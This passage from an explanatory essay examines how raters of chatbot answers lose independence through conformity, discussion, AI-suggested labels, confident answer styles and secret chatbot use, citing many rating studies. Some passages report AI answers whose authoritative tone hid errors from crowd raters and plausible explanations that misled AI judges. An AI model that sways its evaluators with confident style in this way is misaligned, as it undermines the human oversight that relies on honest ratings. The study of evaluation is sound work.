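Here each error is a squared distance from the correct score, and the spread is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Suppose the correct score for an answer is 2 and five raters give it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3, so the mean's error is 1, the spread is 2 and the average individual error is 3. The raters see the mean, and each moves halfway towards it, to 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The average individual error halves to 1.5, but only because the spread has fallen to 0.5. The mean is still 3, so its error is still 1. The correct score, which was inside the range of ratings, is now at the bottom of it. Anyone who saw only the revised scores would think the raters were fairly sure of a 3.

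Lorenz and colleagues found a slight improvement in the groups that saw averages, which they attributed to the particular questions asked. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed so high that the displayed average exceeded the true answer, so people who moved towards it often moved in the right direction. The researchers also excluded four absurd answers that participants had entered to see how they would affect the average or the on-screen graph.

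In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found a clearer improvement. They recruited people online in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In one arrangement, each person had four neighbours and saw only the average of their answers. Participants answered once alone, then revised their answers twice, and earned more for accurate answers.

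Across 13 such groups, the distance between the group's average and the truth fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and 12 of the 13 improved. In eight control groups, whose members revised without seeing anyone else's answers, the distance hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68). The groups that shared answers improved overall because people with worse first answers tended to revise more, even when they were no further from their neighbours' average, so the group's average moved towards the answers of its more accurate members.

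This is good evidence that influence can help, but it increased agreement much more than accuracy. The spread of answers fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations, while the error of the average fell by only 11%. An organiser who took the narrower spread as a measure of accuracy would have been badly overconfident, even in this experiment, where influence helped.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which predates Becker and colleagues' experiment, offers one explanation for such different results. It presents a mathematical model of such groups and concludes that whether influence helps or harms is a badly posed question in general, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four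 experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker and their colleagues. Groups were more likely to improve after contact when their first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses. A few such guesses can pull a plain average far above the true value. In the Zurich experiment, the average guess for the number of murders was 838, when the true number was 198. Contact helps in such cases because it reduces the weight of the highest guesses. When first estimates had no long tail, groups did better if nobody had much more influence than anyone else.

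Almaatouq and colleagues studied only numerical estimates of a true quantity, but their explanation suggests that raters have less to gain from this kind of contact. A five-point scale rules out extreme answers such as 4,000, and even the most eccentric rater on a panel of five can shift the average by less than one point. Contact can therefore correct few wild guesses, but it still reduces the raters' independence.

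### Wanting to fit in

People also give answers they don't believe. Asch (1952) asked groups of eight to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a given line. Seven of them were working with the experimenter and, in some rounds, all gave the same wrong answer. People working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

Franzen and Mader (*The power of social influence*, 2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people, each of whom faced five of the researchers' accomplices. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, which matches Asch's original result. When the researchers paid for correct answers, the figure fell to 25%. In a version about political opinions, participants conformed 38% of the time.

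About two-thirds of the answers Asch's participants gave under pressure were correct, though the result is often told as if most people simply gave in. The British Psychological Society points out that 95% of participants defied the majority at least once, a figure that textbooks leave out in favour of the 75% who gave in at least once. Many of those who had gone along told Asch afterwards that they knew all along the group was wrong but felt awkward disagreeing.

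Those interviews suggest that hiding raters' scores from their colleagues would remedy some conformity. It would bring back a rater's earlier opinion if they were only being polite, but not if they had changed their mind. To tell the two apart, psychologists compare the answers people give in public with those they give in private after hearing the same group, a method that *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* discusses and tries to improve. An organiser could do something similar by asking raters to score a few items again in private after a meeting. Scores that return to their earlier values suggest that the raters were being polite, while scores that don't change back suggest that they were persuaded.

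Paying participants for accuracy removed only about a quarter of the errors in Franzen and Mader's experiment, and this was possible only because the experimenters knew how long the lines were. Organisers who hire raters often have no answer key, so they reward agreement. If a rater believes that an answer about a drug dose omits only the daily maximum, and the other raters disagree, the rater must choose between giving the rating they think is right and matching the others to look reliable.

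### Yielding to status or confidence

Becker and colleagues also tested a network in which a randomly chosen participant occupied the centre and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. When the central person's answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01.

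Nobody in this experiment could have used past results to pick the best person to put at the centre, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were below 0.05). Past results are a better guide in specialised work, where a paediatric pharmacist will probably beat a novelist on one dose question after another. But the people who dominate a conversation don't always do so because they know more.

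Confidence is another reason. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which people changed their predictions for the worse after seeing how confident others were. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments with questions that suggest a single compelling but wrong answer. Groups often settled on that answer even when they could have worked out the right one by logic. People who initially admitted they were unsure learned more from the exchange than people who were confidently wrong.

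The dose answer is tricky in the same way. Everything it states is correct, but it leaves out something it should include. The rater who missed the omission may well be the most confident rater, because they have compared every sentence with the chart and found no mistake.

Speaking first might also give people more influence. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which the first solution anyone proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' earlier private opinions did. A 1991 study found that participants' status mattered too. But in both studies, people chose whether to speak first. Assertive people may be more likely both to speak first and to persuade the group, in which case speaking order would have no effect of its own.

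Stelmakh and colleagues separated the two with a randomised trial at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. They chose 1,544 papers whose reviewers had given different scores, preferring borderline cases. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then the least favourable to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The reviewers did not know they were in an experiment.

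The requests worked reasonably well. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussion had initially given an average of 4.03 in the first group of papers and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, whereas it should have accepted more of the first if opening speakers swayed the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval allows for an advantage of at most about one percentage point for the first group. The effect of speaking order itself could be somewhat larger, because many reviewers ignored the request. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second.

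So the first speaker had no special influence on these reviewers, though the reviewers did still influence each other. In both groups of papers, the spread of scores fell by about a fifth while the average hardly changed, much as in Zurich. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite a randomised study from 2019 that found that other people's opinions strongly affected experts' evaluations.

The conditions of the trial probably matter as much as its result. Before the discussion opened, every reviewer had read the paper, written a review and submitted a score, and could read the other reviews. The first speaker was therefore telling them nothing new, and each had a position to defend. Five raters who hear one confident opinion before reading the answer lack these protections, because the opinion is new to them and they haven't yet formed their own.

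### Contact between people who rate AI

The best-known account of pressure among AI raters is a September 2025 *Guardian* article by Varsha Bansal about people who rate Google's chatbot Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom it quotes, reposted the article in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

One rater said that she usually saw a prompt and two responses, and chose the one that better fitted the guidelines. After raters submitted their ratings, other raters received the same cases. If two raters' ratings differed, they held a consensus meeting to clarify the difference. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

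Casilli said that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway a group's decision and skew the results. According to the article, researchers also think this way of working can improve accuracy. Google said that raters' judgements are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Its statement did not address the meetings, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

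Bansal spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, but the claim about bullying comes from only one anonymous worker. Nobody has published the ratings from before and after the meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how often people gave way or whether the revised answers were worse, since a domineering rater is sometimes right.

But the account is plausible given the conditions other raters described. One said her time limit had shrunk from 30 minutes per task to 15. Several workers said rolling layoffs had reduced the workforce to about 1,500. A rater in that position might reasonably decide that defending a minority verdict wasn't worth the time or the risk.

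The raters also complained of working in silos. If both complaints are accurate, the raters judged most items alone and were in contact only about the ones they disagreed on, where a second opinion is most useful. If the company kept only the rating they agreed on, it would have lost the evidence that the item was difficult.

Some companies schedule time for AI trainers to work together. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes contractors who trained AI for Uber, three of whom worked on Google projects. Uber told two of the workers that at least 70% of their hours had to fall between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time, "to facilitate real-time collaboration and regular standup meetings". The report does not establish that they discussed individual ratings, but it shows that people who work from home can still be in contact with one another.

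Freelance crowd workers have no such meetings, but many of them talk on forums, where they compare clients and trade advice about tasks. Much of this, such as complaints about clients who pay late, doesn't affect the ratings. But if someone posted a verdict on a particular item, some workers would copy it. And if someone warned that a client rejects workers who mark too many answers unsafe, hundreds of people could become more lenient at once without discussing any item. The organiser would see a drop in "unsafe" verdicts and might conclude that the chatbot had improved.

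Contact between raters is hard to detect from ratings alone, even with unusually good records. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They worked through seven batches of 500 after a training round, and the software recorded the time of every label. The researchers grouped the tweets by the time between each tweet's first and last labels, and measured agreement with a version of kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance.

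| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues say that the students worked independently and could not see one another's labels. They suggest that people who label a tweet at nearly the same moment have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly, and that no work done in between has shifted their standards. The researchers recommend that all labellers finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, and where possible label the same tweets together in live online sessions.

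Conversation between the students would produce the same pattern. The software hid the labels, but it could not stop the students from talking in a room or on a call. They labeled a quarter of the tweets within a minute of each other. Because they typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, they had to be within a few tweets of the same place in the batch at those times, which suggests that they sometimes worked in the same session.

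The pattern of the decline also fits contact between raters at least as well as shared attention. Kappa dropped from 0.98 to 0.80 once the labels were more than a minute apart, then stayed at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day, whereas energy and standards should drift gradually over hours. The near-perfect agreement within a minute is also odd, because the researchers describe the boundary between negative and neutral tweets, where most disagreements arose, as ambiguous.

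This doesn't prove that the students talked. Only 120 tweets fell between one minute and one hour, so the sharp drop may be partly chance. The early batches had the shortest gaps and the highest agreement, but the students were then fresh from training and had no end-of-term deadlines. Two of the three later began to give long runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention. Timing, fatigue and possibly contact all changed together, and timestamps aren't enough to separate their effects.

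A small experiment could test whether labellers agree more because they share attention or because they copy each other. An organiser would randomly assign tweets to be labelled at the same time in separate rooms, at the same time in one room, or days apart. If the people in separate rooms also reached an agreement score of 0.98, shared attention would be enough to explain the result. If only the people in one room did, the live sessions that Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend would raise agreement by letting labellers copy each other. An answer key for some of the tweets would show whether accuracy rose too.

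## How raters who never meet can still be contaminated

Isolation stops raters from influencing one another, but they still see the same material. A label suggested by an AI system, or a persuasive explanation from the chatbot being rated, can push them all towards the same mistake.

Suppose five isolated raters judge whether answers about doses are safe, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The organiser then adds an AI judge's suggested verdict to each item. The judge is also right 70% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the raters'. Each rater accepts the suggestion without thinking on a different random half of the items and ignores it on the rest.

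Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but 85% of the time when the suggestion is right and 35% when it is wrong. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25, and by the effective-number formula the five raters are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. The majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 75%.

The organiser's quality checks would still show better results. Any two raters would agree on 68.5% of items instead of 58%. If the organiser checked the AI judge against the majority verdicts, the judge would match them 91% of the time instead of 63%, although it would be no more accurate than before.

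### Labels that an AI suggests

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with crowd workers. The workers read 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and community support. For each quote, they picked every label that applied from a list of 20, which included "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote independently, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

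Each worker did the task in one of four ways:

- with no suggestions
- with a list of GPT-4's labels after the quote, introduced as "Suggested tags"
- with the same list, introduced as "Suggested tags from AI"
- with GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the answer form

The researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, and again with GPT-4 on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston. Schroeder and colleagues report 350 annotators in the published abstract and 410 in the preprint, with about 7,000 annotations in both.

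GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time, although the researchers had expected them to. Workers in the New York experiment took an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Only the assisted workers had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the extra time. Assisted workers felt they understood the task better, but they failed comprehension checks about as often as the others.

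A majority of the five raters chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they could not see them and 81–87% when they could, whether or not the screen said that the labels came from an AI.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels, using a measure called F1. For any one label, precision is the share of the quotes GPT-4 gave it to that the raters gave it to as well. Recall is the share of the quotes the raters gave it to that GPT-4 also found. F1 combines them:

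F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose GPT-4 gives a label to 20 quotes, unassisted raters give it to 10, and 8 quotes are on both lists. Precision is 8/20, or 0.4, recall is 8/10, or 0.8, and F1 is 0.53. Raters who see GPT-4's suggestions might instead give the label to 20 quotes, 18 of them from GPT-4's list. Precision, recall and F1 would then all be 0.9, even though GPT-4's labels were the same.

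GPT-4's F1 score averaged .47 across the 20 labels when measured against labels from unassisted raters, and .79 when measured against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 in the same comparison.

The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The task has no agreed right answers, and unassisted workers agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, so GPT-4 may have caught things they missed. The two models agreed with each other (F1 of .62) more than either agreed with the unassisted raters, which could mean that both applied the labels well or that both misapplied them in the same way. In either case, .79 is not a fair score, because GPT-4 had helped produce the labels used to calculate it.

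The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the New Yorkers. Unassisted raters found only 4 quotes in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, making reliance on data the rarest of three personal motives. Raters who had seen GPT-4's list found 19 such quotes.

Agreement also rose. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the form highlighted those labels. Unaided raters disagree partly because one overlooks a label and another interprets its definition broadly. Suggestions remove many of these differences, because all five raters start from the same list and only need to object to what looks wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so it does not account for this effect.

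### Checking an answer that is already on view

Survey researchers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. When one clerk turns a person's written answer about their job into a numerical code, a second clerk can check it by choosing a code without seeing the first and then comparing the two. The second clerk can also look at the first code and decide whether it is right, which researchers call dependent verification. A clerk who checks this way risks approving a code they would never have chosen on their own.

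Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI suggestions in *Bias in the Loop*. They drew on the survey literature for four reasons why people approve wrong entries: people save effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, trust sources they like, and assume that a system's output follows some logic.

In their experiment, 2,784 crowd workers each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. In fact the researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong. They varied three things at random:

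- Some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then measured accuracy on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. Even three wrong suggestions in a row did not make people noticeably better at catching later errors.

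Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. Requiring corrections is therefore harmful only where a missed error is worse than a false alarm, as it would be with dose answers. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, but they did not test this.

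The best predictor of performance was a worker's attitude to AI. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. The more sceptical respondents raised more false alarms but missed fewer errors, and were more accurate overall. Workers who spent longer on the task also missed fewer errors, after allowing for other differences. Those who had not taken the survey, more than half of the participants, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. If that is typical, five people hired in the usual way will tend to be lenient towards the same wrong suggestions, and an organiser could improve the panel by recruiting some sceptics.

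Trust in AI explains only some of the errors. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Because every worker saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how well they would have done without any. In a 2010 study of grammatical labelling that Beck and colleagues cite, people's errors were more random when they labelled from scratch and more systematic when they corrected a machine's labels. Adding raters can average out random errors but not systematic ones.

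An organiser can keep a machine's verdict from influencing raters by having them grade the answer first. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an undated post by an evaluation researcher, cites a 2024 experiment on the usual sequence, in which the system gives its assessment and a person then confirms or changes it. People usually agreed with the system, even when it was wrong. Grading first removes this influence, but it leaves raters without help on long answers and complicated criteria, and their standards tend to shift as they work.

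### Confident style, answer order and guidelines

The tone of an answer can also mislead every rater who reads it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

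| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers found an error in | The researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative answers had errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet the crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The models are long out of date, and the researchers who supplied the reference verdicts knew what they were testing for. Still, the crowd figures already combined several people's verdicts on each answer, which had not helped because most of those people had missed the same errors.

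The order of two answers can have a similar effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose whichever is on the left 60% of the time. If all five raters see the same answer on the left, it will win the majority vote 68% of the time. If a program shuffles the sides separately for each rater, each answer will win half the time. The order of items may matter too, since Beck and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that it changes the labels people give. Five raters who have just read a dangerous answer may all overrate the mediocre one that follows. Shuffling will stop the raters from sharing a bias, though it won't remove the bias from any single rating.

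Guidelines are a harder case, because the organiser wants raters to share a definition of "safe". But worked examples can also influence what raters look for. If the only example of an unsafe answer about dosage states the wrong amount, raters will look for wrong amounts, and may pass an answer that gives the right amount but leaves out the daily maximum.

Hosking and colleagues found a related effect when they asked one group to check answers for a list of errors before scoring their overall quality, and another group to give only the overall score. The first group's scores tracked the listed errors more closely. An organiser would want this if the list is complete, but an error missing from an incomplete list will probably count for less than it should. An organiser could test whether examples are influencing the verdicts by giving half of the raters a different set and comparing the results.

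The University of New Hampshire post suggests having experts decide what information an answer needs, then having a language model search large numbers of answers for it. An expert who did this for the dose question would probably write down the daily maximum before any chatbot's answer could distract them. But if the expert forgot the maximum, every verdict based on the list would share the mistake, so it would be sensible to have two experts write separate lists independently.

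### Reading the model's reasoning

Some raters judge a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. This is a different task, because reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, or contain no mistakes but omit something essential. Raters who read the reasoning before forming a view of the answer are also doing a form of dependent verification, and the reasoning gives them a much longer suggestion than the answer alone. In the dose example, the model might look up the amount per kilogram, multiply it by the child's weight and state the interval between doses. A rater could confirm that every step is correct and never think about the total for the day.

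Researchers have not settled whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that most could not solve themselves. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

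| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning and explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both, and people did best on wrong answers with the two-sided version. But with 25 people per condition, each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could produce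 differences of ten points or more.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clearer benefit on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% of questions correctly, while those who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% correctly. The explanation group also recovered from wrong predictions more often than any other group, but only 47.5% of the time.

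The type of question may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument about it, whereas few high school graduates can check a derivation in advanced physics. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier work that found explanations help only when people can verify the answer. If so, a rater with a dosing handbook may gain from the chatbot's reasoning, while a rater without one can only judge how plausible it sounds.

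*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers. Adding a plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected those answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and a deliberately persuasive explanation was no more effective than an ordinary one. However, two of the judges rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was added.

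The layout of reasoning affects how well people can judge it. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it with a single planted error. Participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time in the format they liked best, which set out a plan before carrying it out. They also raised more false alarms with that format. All the final answers were correct, so the experiment does not show whether the step-by-step format would also have helped people reject wrong answers.

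Omissions are especially easy to miss. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each looked for errors in one example of AI reasoning about a moral situation. Participants reported an error in 69% of the examples with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the examples that had none. Confident wording lowered the overall rate of reported errors from 47.0% to 40.5%. That rate seems to include the examples without errors, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for omissions.

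Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the AI's verdict tended to report fewer errors in its reasoning. Agreement may make people read less critically, or people may agree because they missed the errors. If the first explanation is even partly right, a rater's judgements of the answer and the reasoning can contaminate each other, because the reasoning makes the answer look better and a rater who likes the answer reads the reasoning less carefully.

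One remedy is to have different raters judge the answer and the reasoning. The first group sees only the question and the chatbot's answer, and decides whether the answer is safe. The second sees the question and the reasoning, without the final answer where the organiser can remove it, and looks for false or missing steps. If the first group marks the dose answer unsafe and the second finds nothing wrong with the reasoning, the organiser knows to look for something the reasoning left out. A single rater who judged both might have passed the answer as well as the reasoning.

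Hosking and colleagues similarly used separate groups to mark errors, score overall quality and rate tone, and barred people from doing more than one type of task. But none of these researchers compared a divided panel with one whose members judged both the answer and the reasoning, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Dividing the panel also requires more raters, and those who judge only the answer don't see reasoning that might have helped them. Alternatively, each rater could record a verdict on the answer before opening the reasoning, which requires fewer raters. This prevents the reasoning from influencing the verdict, but the verdict could still influence how the rater judges the reasoning.

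### Raters who consult a chatbot

Some raters introduce a shared influence that the organiser doesn't know about. If three out of five raters paste each item into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, that verdict will always be the majority. If the same chatbot is also being tested, it will be evaluating its own outputs.

In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. They could estimate this because the workers submitted text, which a detector can analyse. A rater who clicks "safe" or "unsafe" leaves much less evidence of having used one.

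*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists several countermeasures that reduce chatbot use but do not end it, such as disabling copy and paste, showing the task as an image and giving workers explicit instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 American crowd workers, with copy and paste disabled and checks for bots in place. Even so, language models agreed with the study's other human coders more than the crowd workers did. An organiser who ranked such workers by agreement might therefore put those who secretly used a chatbot near the top.

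The newest large-scale evidence comes from academic peer review, where raters write enough for an AI-text detector to examine. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran one on conference and journal reviews. It flagged close to 45% of reviews for ICLR 2026, compared with at most 0.4% from any source before 2023. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a language model had only polished, so a flag doesn't mean that an AI supplied the opinions.

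Gusev then compared the problems listed in each pair of reviews of the same paper. The overlap is the share of problems on the shorter list that also appear on the longer one. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews listed about as many problems as before, but a third review added an average of 5.46 new ones to the first two, down from 6.12.

Two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of it, so the paper's particular flaws can't explain the gap. Similar wording explains little of it, because human reviews overlapped less than one point more after a language model rewrote them. Gusev also found no such gap in reviews from before ChatGPT when he compared those the detector scored highest with the rest.

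The comparison doesn't prove that chatbots caused the overlap. Reviewers who use them may differ in other ways, and overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, possibly because the detector missed some chatbot use. Two reviewers may also raise the same problem because it is real. A language model extracted and matched the criticisms, and people checked the extraction but not the matching.

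Scores may be less vulnerable than written criticisms. Gusev cites a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that compared banning language models with allowing limited use. Allowing limited use made reviews 5.5–7% longer but barely changed scores or decisions.

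## When discussion makes ratings better and when it makes them worse

Isolating raters protects them from their colleagues' mistakes but also keeps them from learning what their colleagues know. Suppose the parent asking about a painkiller mentions that the child takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen and gives the right dose for the child's weight. Four of the five raters check the dose and score the answer 5 out of 5. The fifth, a pharmacist, knows that ibuprofen makes dangerous bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin, and scores it 1. The average is still a high 4.2, and the majority verdict is "safe".

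Hiring more isolated raters would make the result worse, because most of them would lack the same fact. If one in five potential raters knows about the interaction, a majority of five raters will mark the answer unsafe 6% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so less than 0.05% of the time.

A short conversation could fix this. The pharmacist points out the interaction, someone looks it up in a handbook, and the other four change their scores. If one informed rater always persuades the rest, a panel of five will catch the interaction whenever it includes at least one informed rater, which is 67% of the time.

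Discussion can also correct a rater who has misread "four hours" as "fourteen hours", or made an arithmetic mistake that a colleague can find by redoing the sum. Colleagues can test the reasons a rater gives, whereas the students in Zurich who saw one another's estimates had only the numbers.

But objections can be mistaken. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that a harmless combination of drugs is dangerous. If the others can't check the claim and give in to whoever objects, a panel of five will reject 23% of safe answers. Five isolated raters deciding by majority vote would reject about 0.1%. The panel therefore needs a handbook to check objections as much as it needs a pharmacist to raise them.

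### Facts that nobody mentions

The pharmacist's knowledge helps the panel only if the pharmacist mentions it. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" experiments, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenter gives every group member the facts that favour a mediocre option, but divides the facts that favour the best option among the members. The group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. When Stasser and Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president, the groups talked mainly about what everyone already knew and usually missed the best candidate.

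This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If each of five raters has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all five know will come up 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only the pharmacist knows.

Groups can also lose a good answer after someone has found it. *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026) gave chess players recruited online three puzzles, each with five possible moves. The players first chose alone, then discussed the puzzles in groups of two to five and chose again. A chess engine ranked the moves, and a player scored 1 for the best move, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

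Across 321 discussions, the average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552. It went up in 157 discussions and down in 114. In 52 discussions, the best move started as a minority's choice and ended as the most common one. In 60, at least one player had chosen the best move at the start, but the group ended up favouring another. Scores still rose on average because the 52 recoveries raised them by 0.41 each, while the 60 losses lowered them by only 0.17 each. In another 11 discussions, the group settled on a best move that nobody had chosen at first.

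This was an easier test than a hidden profile, because every player could see the whole board and a player with the best move could try to demonstrate it by talking through the replies. Even so, groups abandoned a best move slightly more often than they adopted one that only a minority had supported. Growing agreement was also a weak sign of success. Among the discussions that increased support for the most common answer, 143 improved the group's score and 102 lowered it.

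### Experiments in which raters argue

The strongest evidence that argument helps labellers comes from an experiment that predates today's chatbots. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. The official rules make this harder than it sounds. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official does not necessarily count as living in the city.

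Workers had to pass a training quiz and then answered every question alone. The software paired workers who disagreed and let them argue in a chat window. Each could then keep or change their answer. A comparison group used an older method, in which workers read a single prewritten argument for the opposing answer and then reconsidered.

Discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the one-shot method. The difference was statistically significant, though the one-shot group had only 12 workers and the discussion group 38. Both groups could reconsider their answers, so a second look alone can't explain the difference. The researchers coded the transcripts and attributed 79% of answer changes to an argument that convinced the worker, and 18% to the worker learning something about the rules.

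Individual accuracy can rise just because people converge, as it did in Zurich, but Chen and colleagues found that the panel improved too. When they statistically combined the answers workers gave after discussion, the result was more accurate than the one-shot method achieved at any budget they simulated.

The gain took extra time and money. A discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for a one-shot reconsideration, largely because workers had to wait for their partners to reply. Workers averaged 7.7 discussions each, which took about 29 minutes in total, while those in the comparison group spent less than 4 minutes reconsidering. Workers also earned 50 cents for each discussion, compared with 5 cents for each reconsideration. Chen and colleagues recommend saving discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. For training data, they think a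 larger number of noisier labels may be better value.

In their second experiment, 12 workers solved seven word puzzles, each with about seven to ten possible answers, and discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The experiment had no comparison group, and the researchers had written each puzzle to have one clearly best answer. The result suggests that discussion can work extremely well when one person can show the others why an answer is right, but it is little evidence that discussion helps people judge whether a chatbot's reply is tactful.

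*Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion helps people identify AI-written text. 49 freelancers read 14 three-paragraph news articles and tried to identify the one paragraph in each that a language model had written. They worked alone first, then in groups of two or three on the same articles. Half of the groups also had a chatbot that asked probing questions without suggesting answers.

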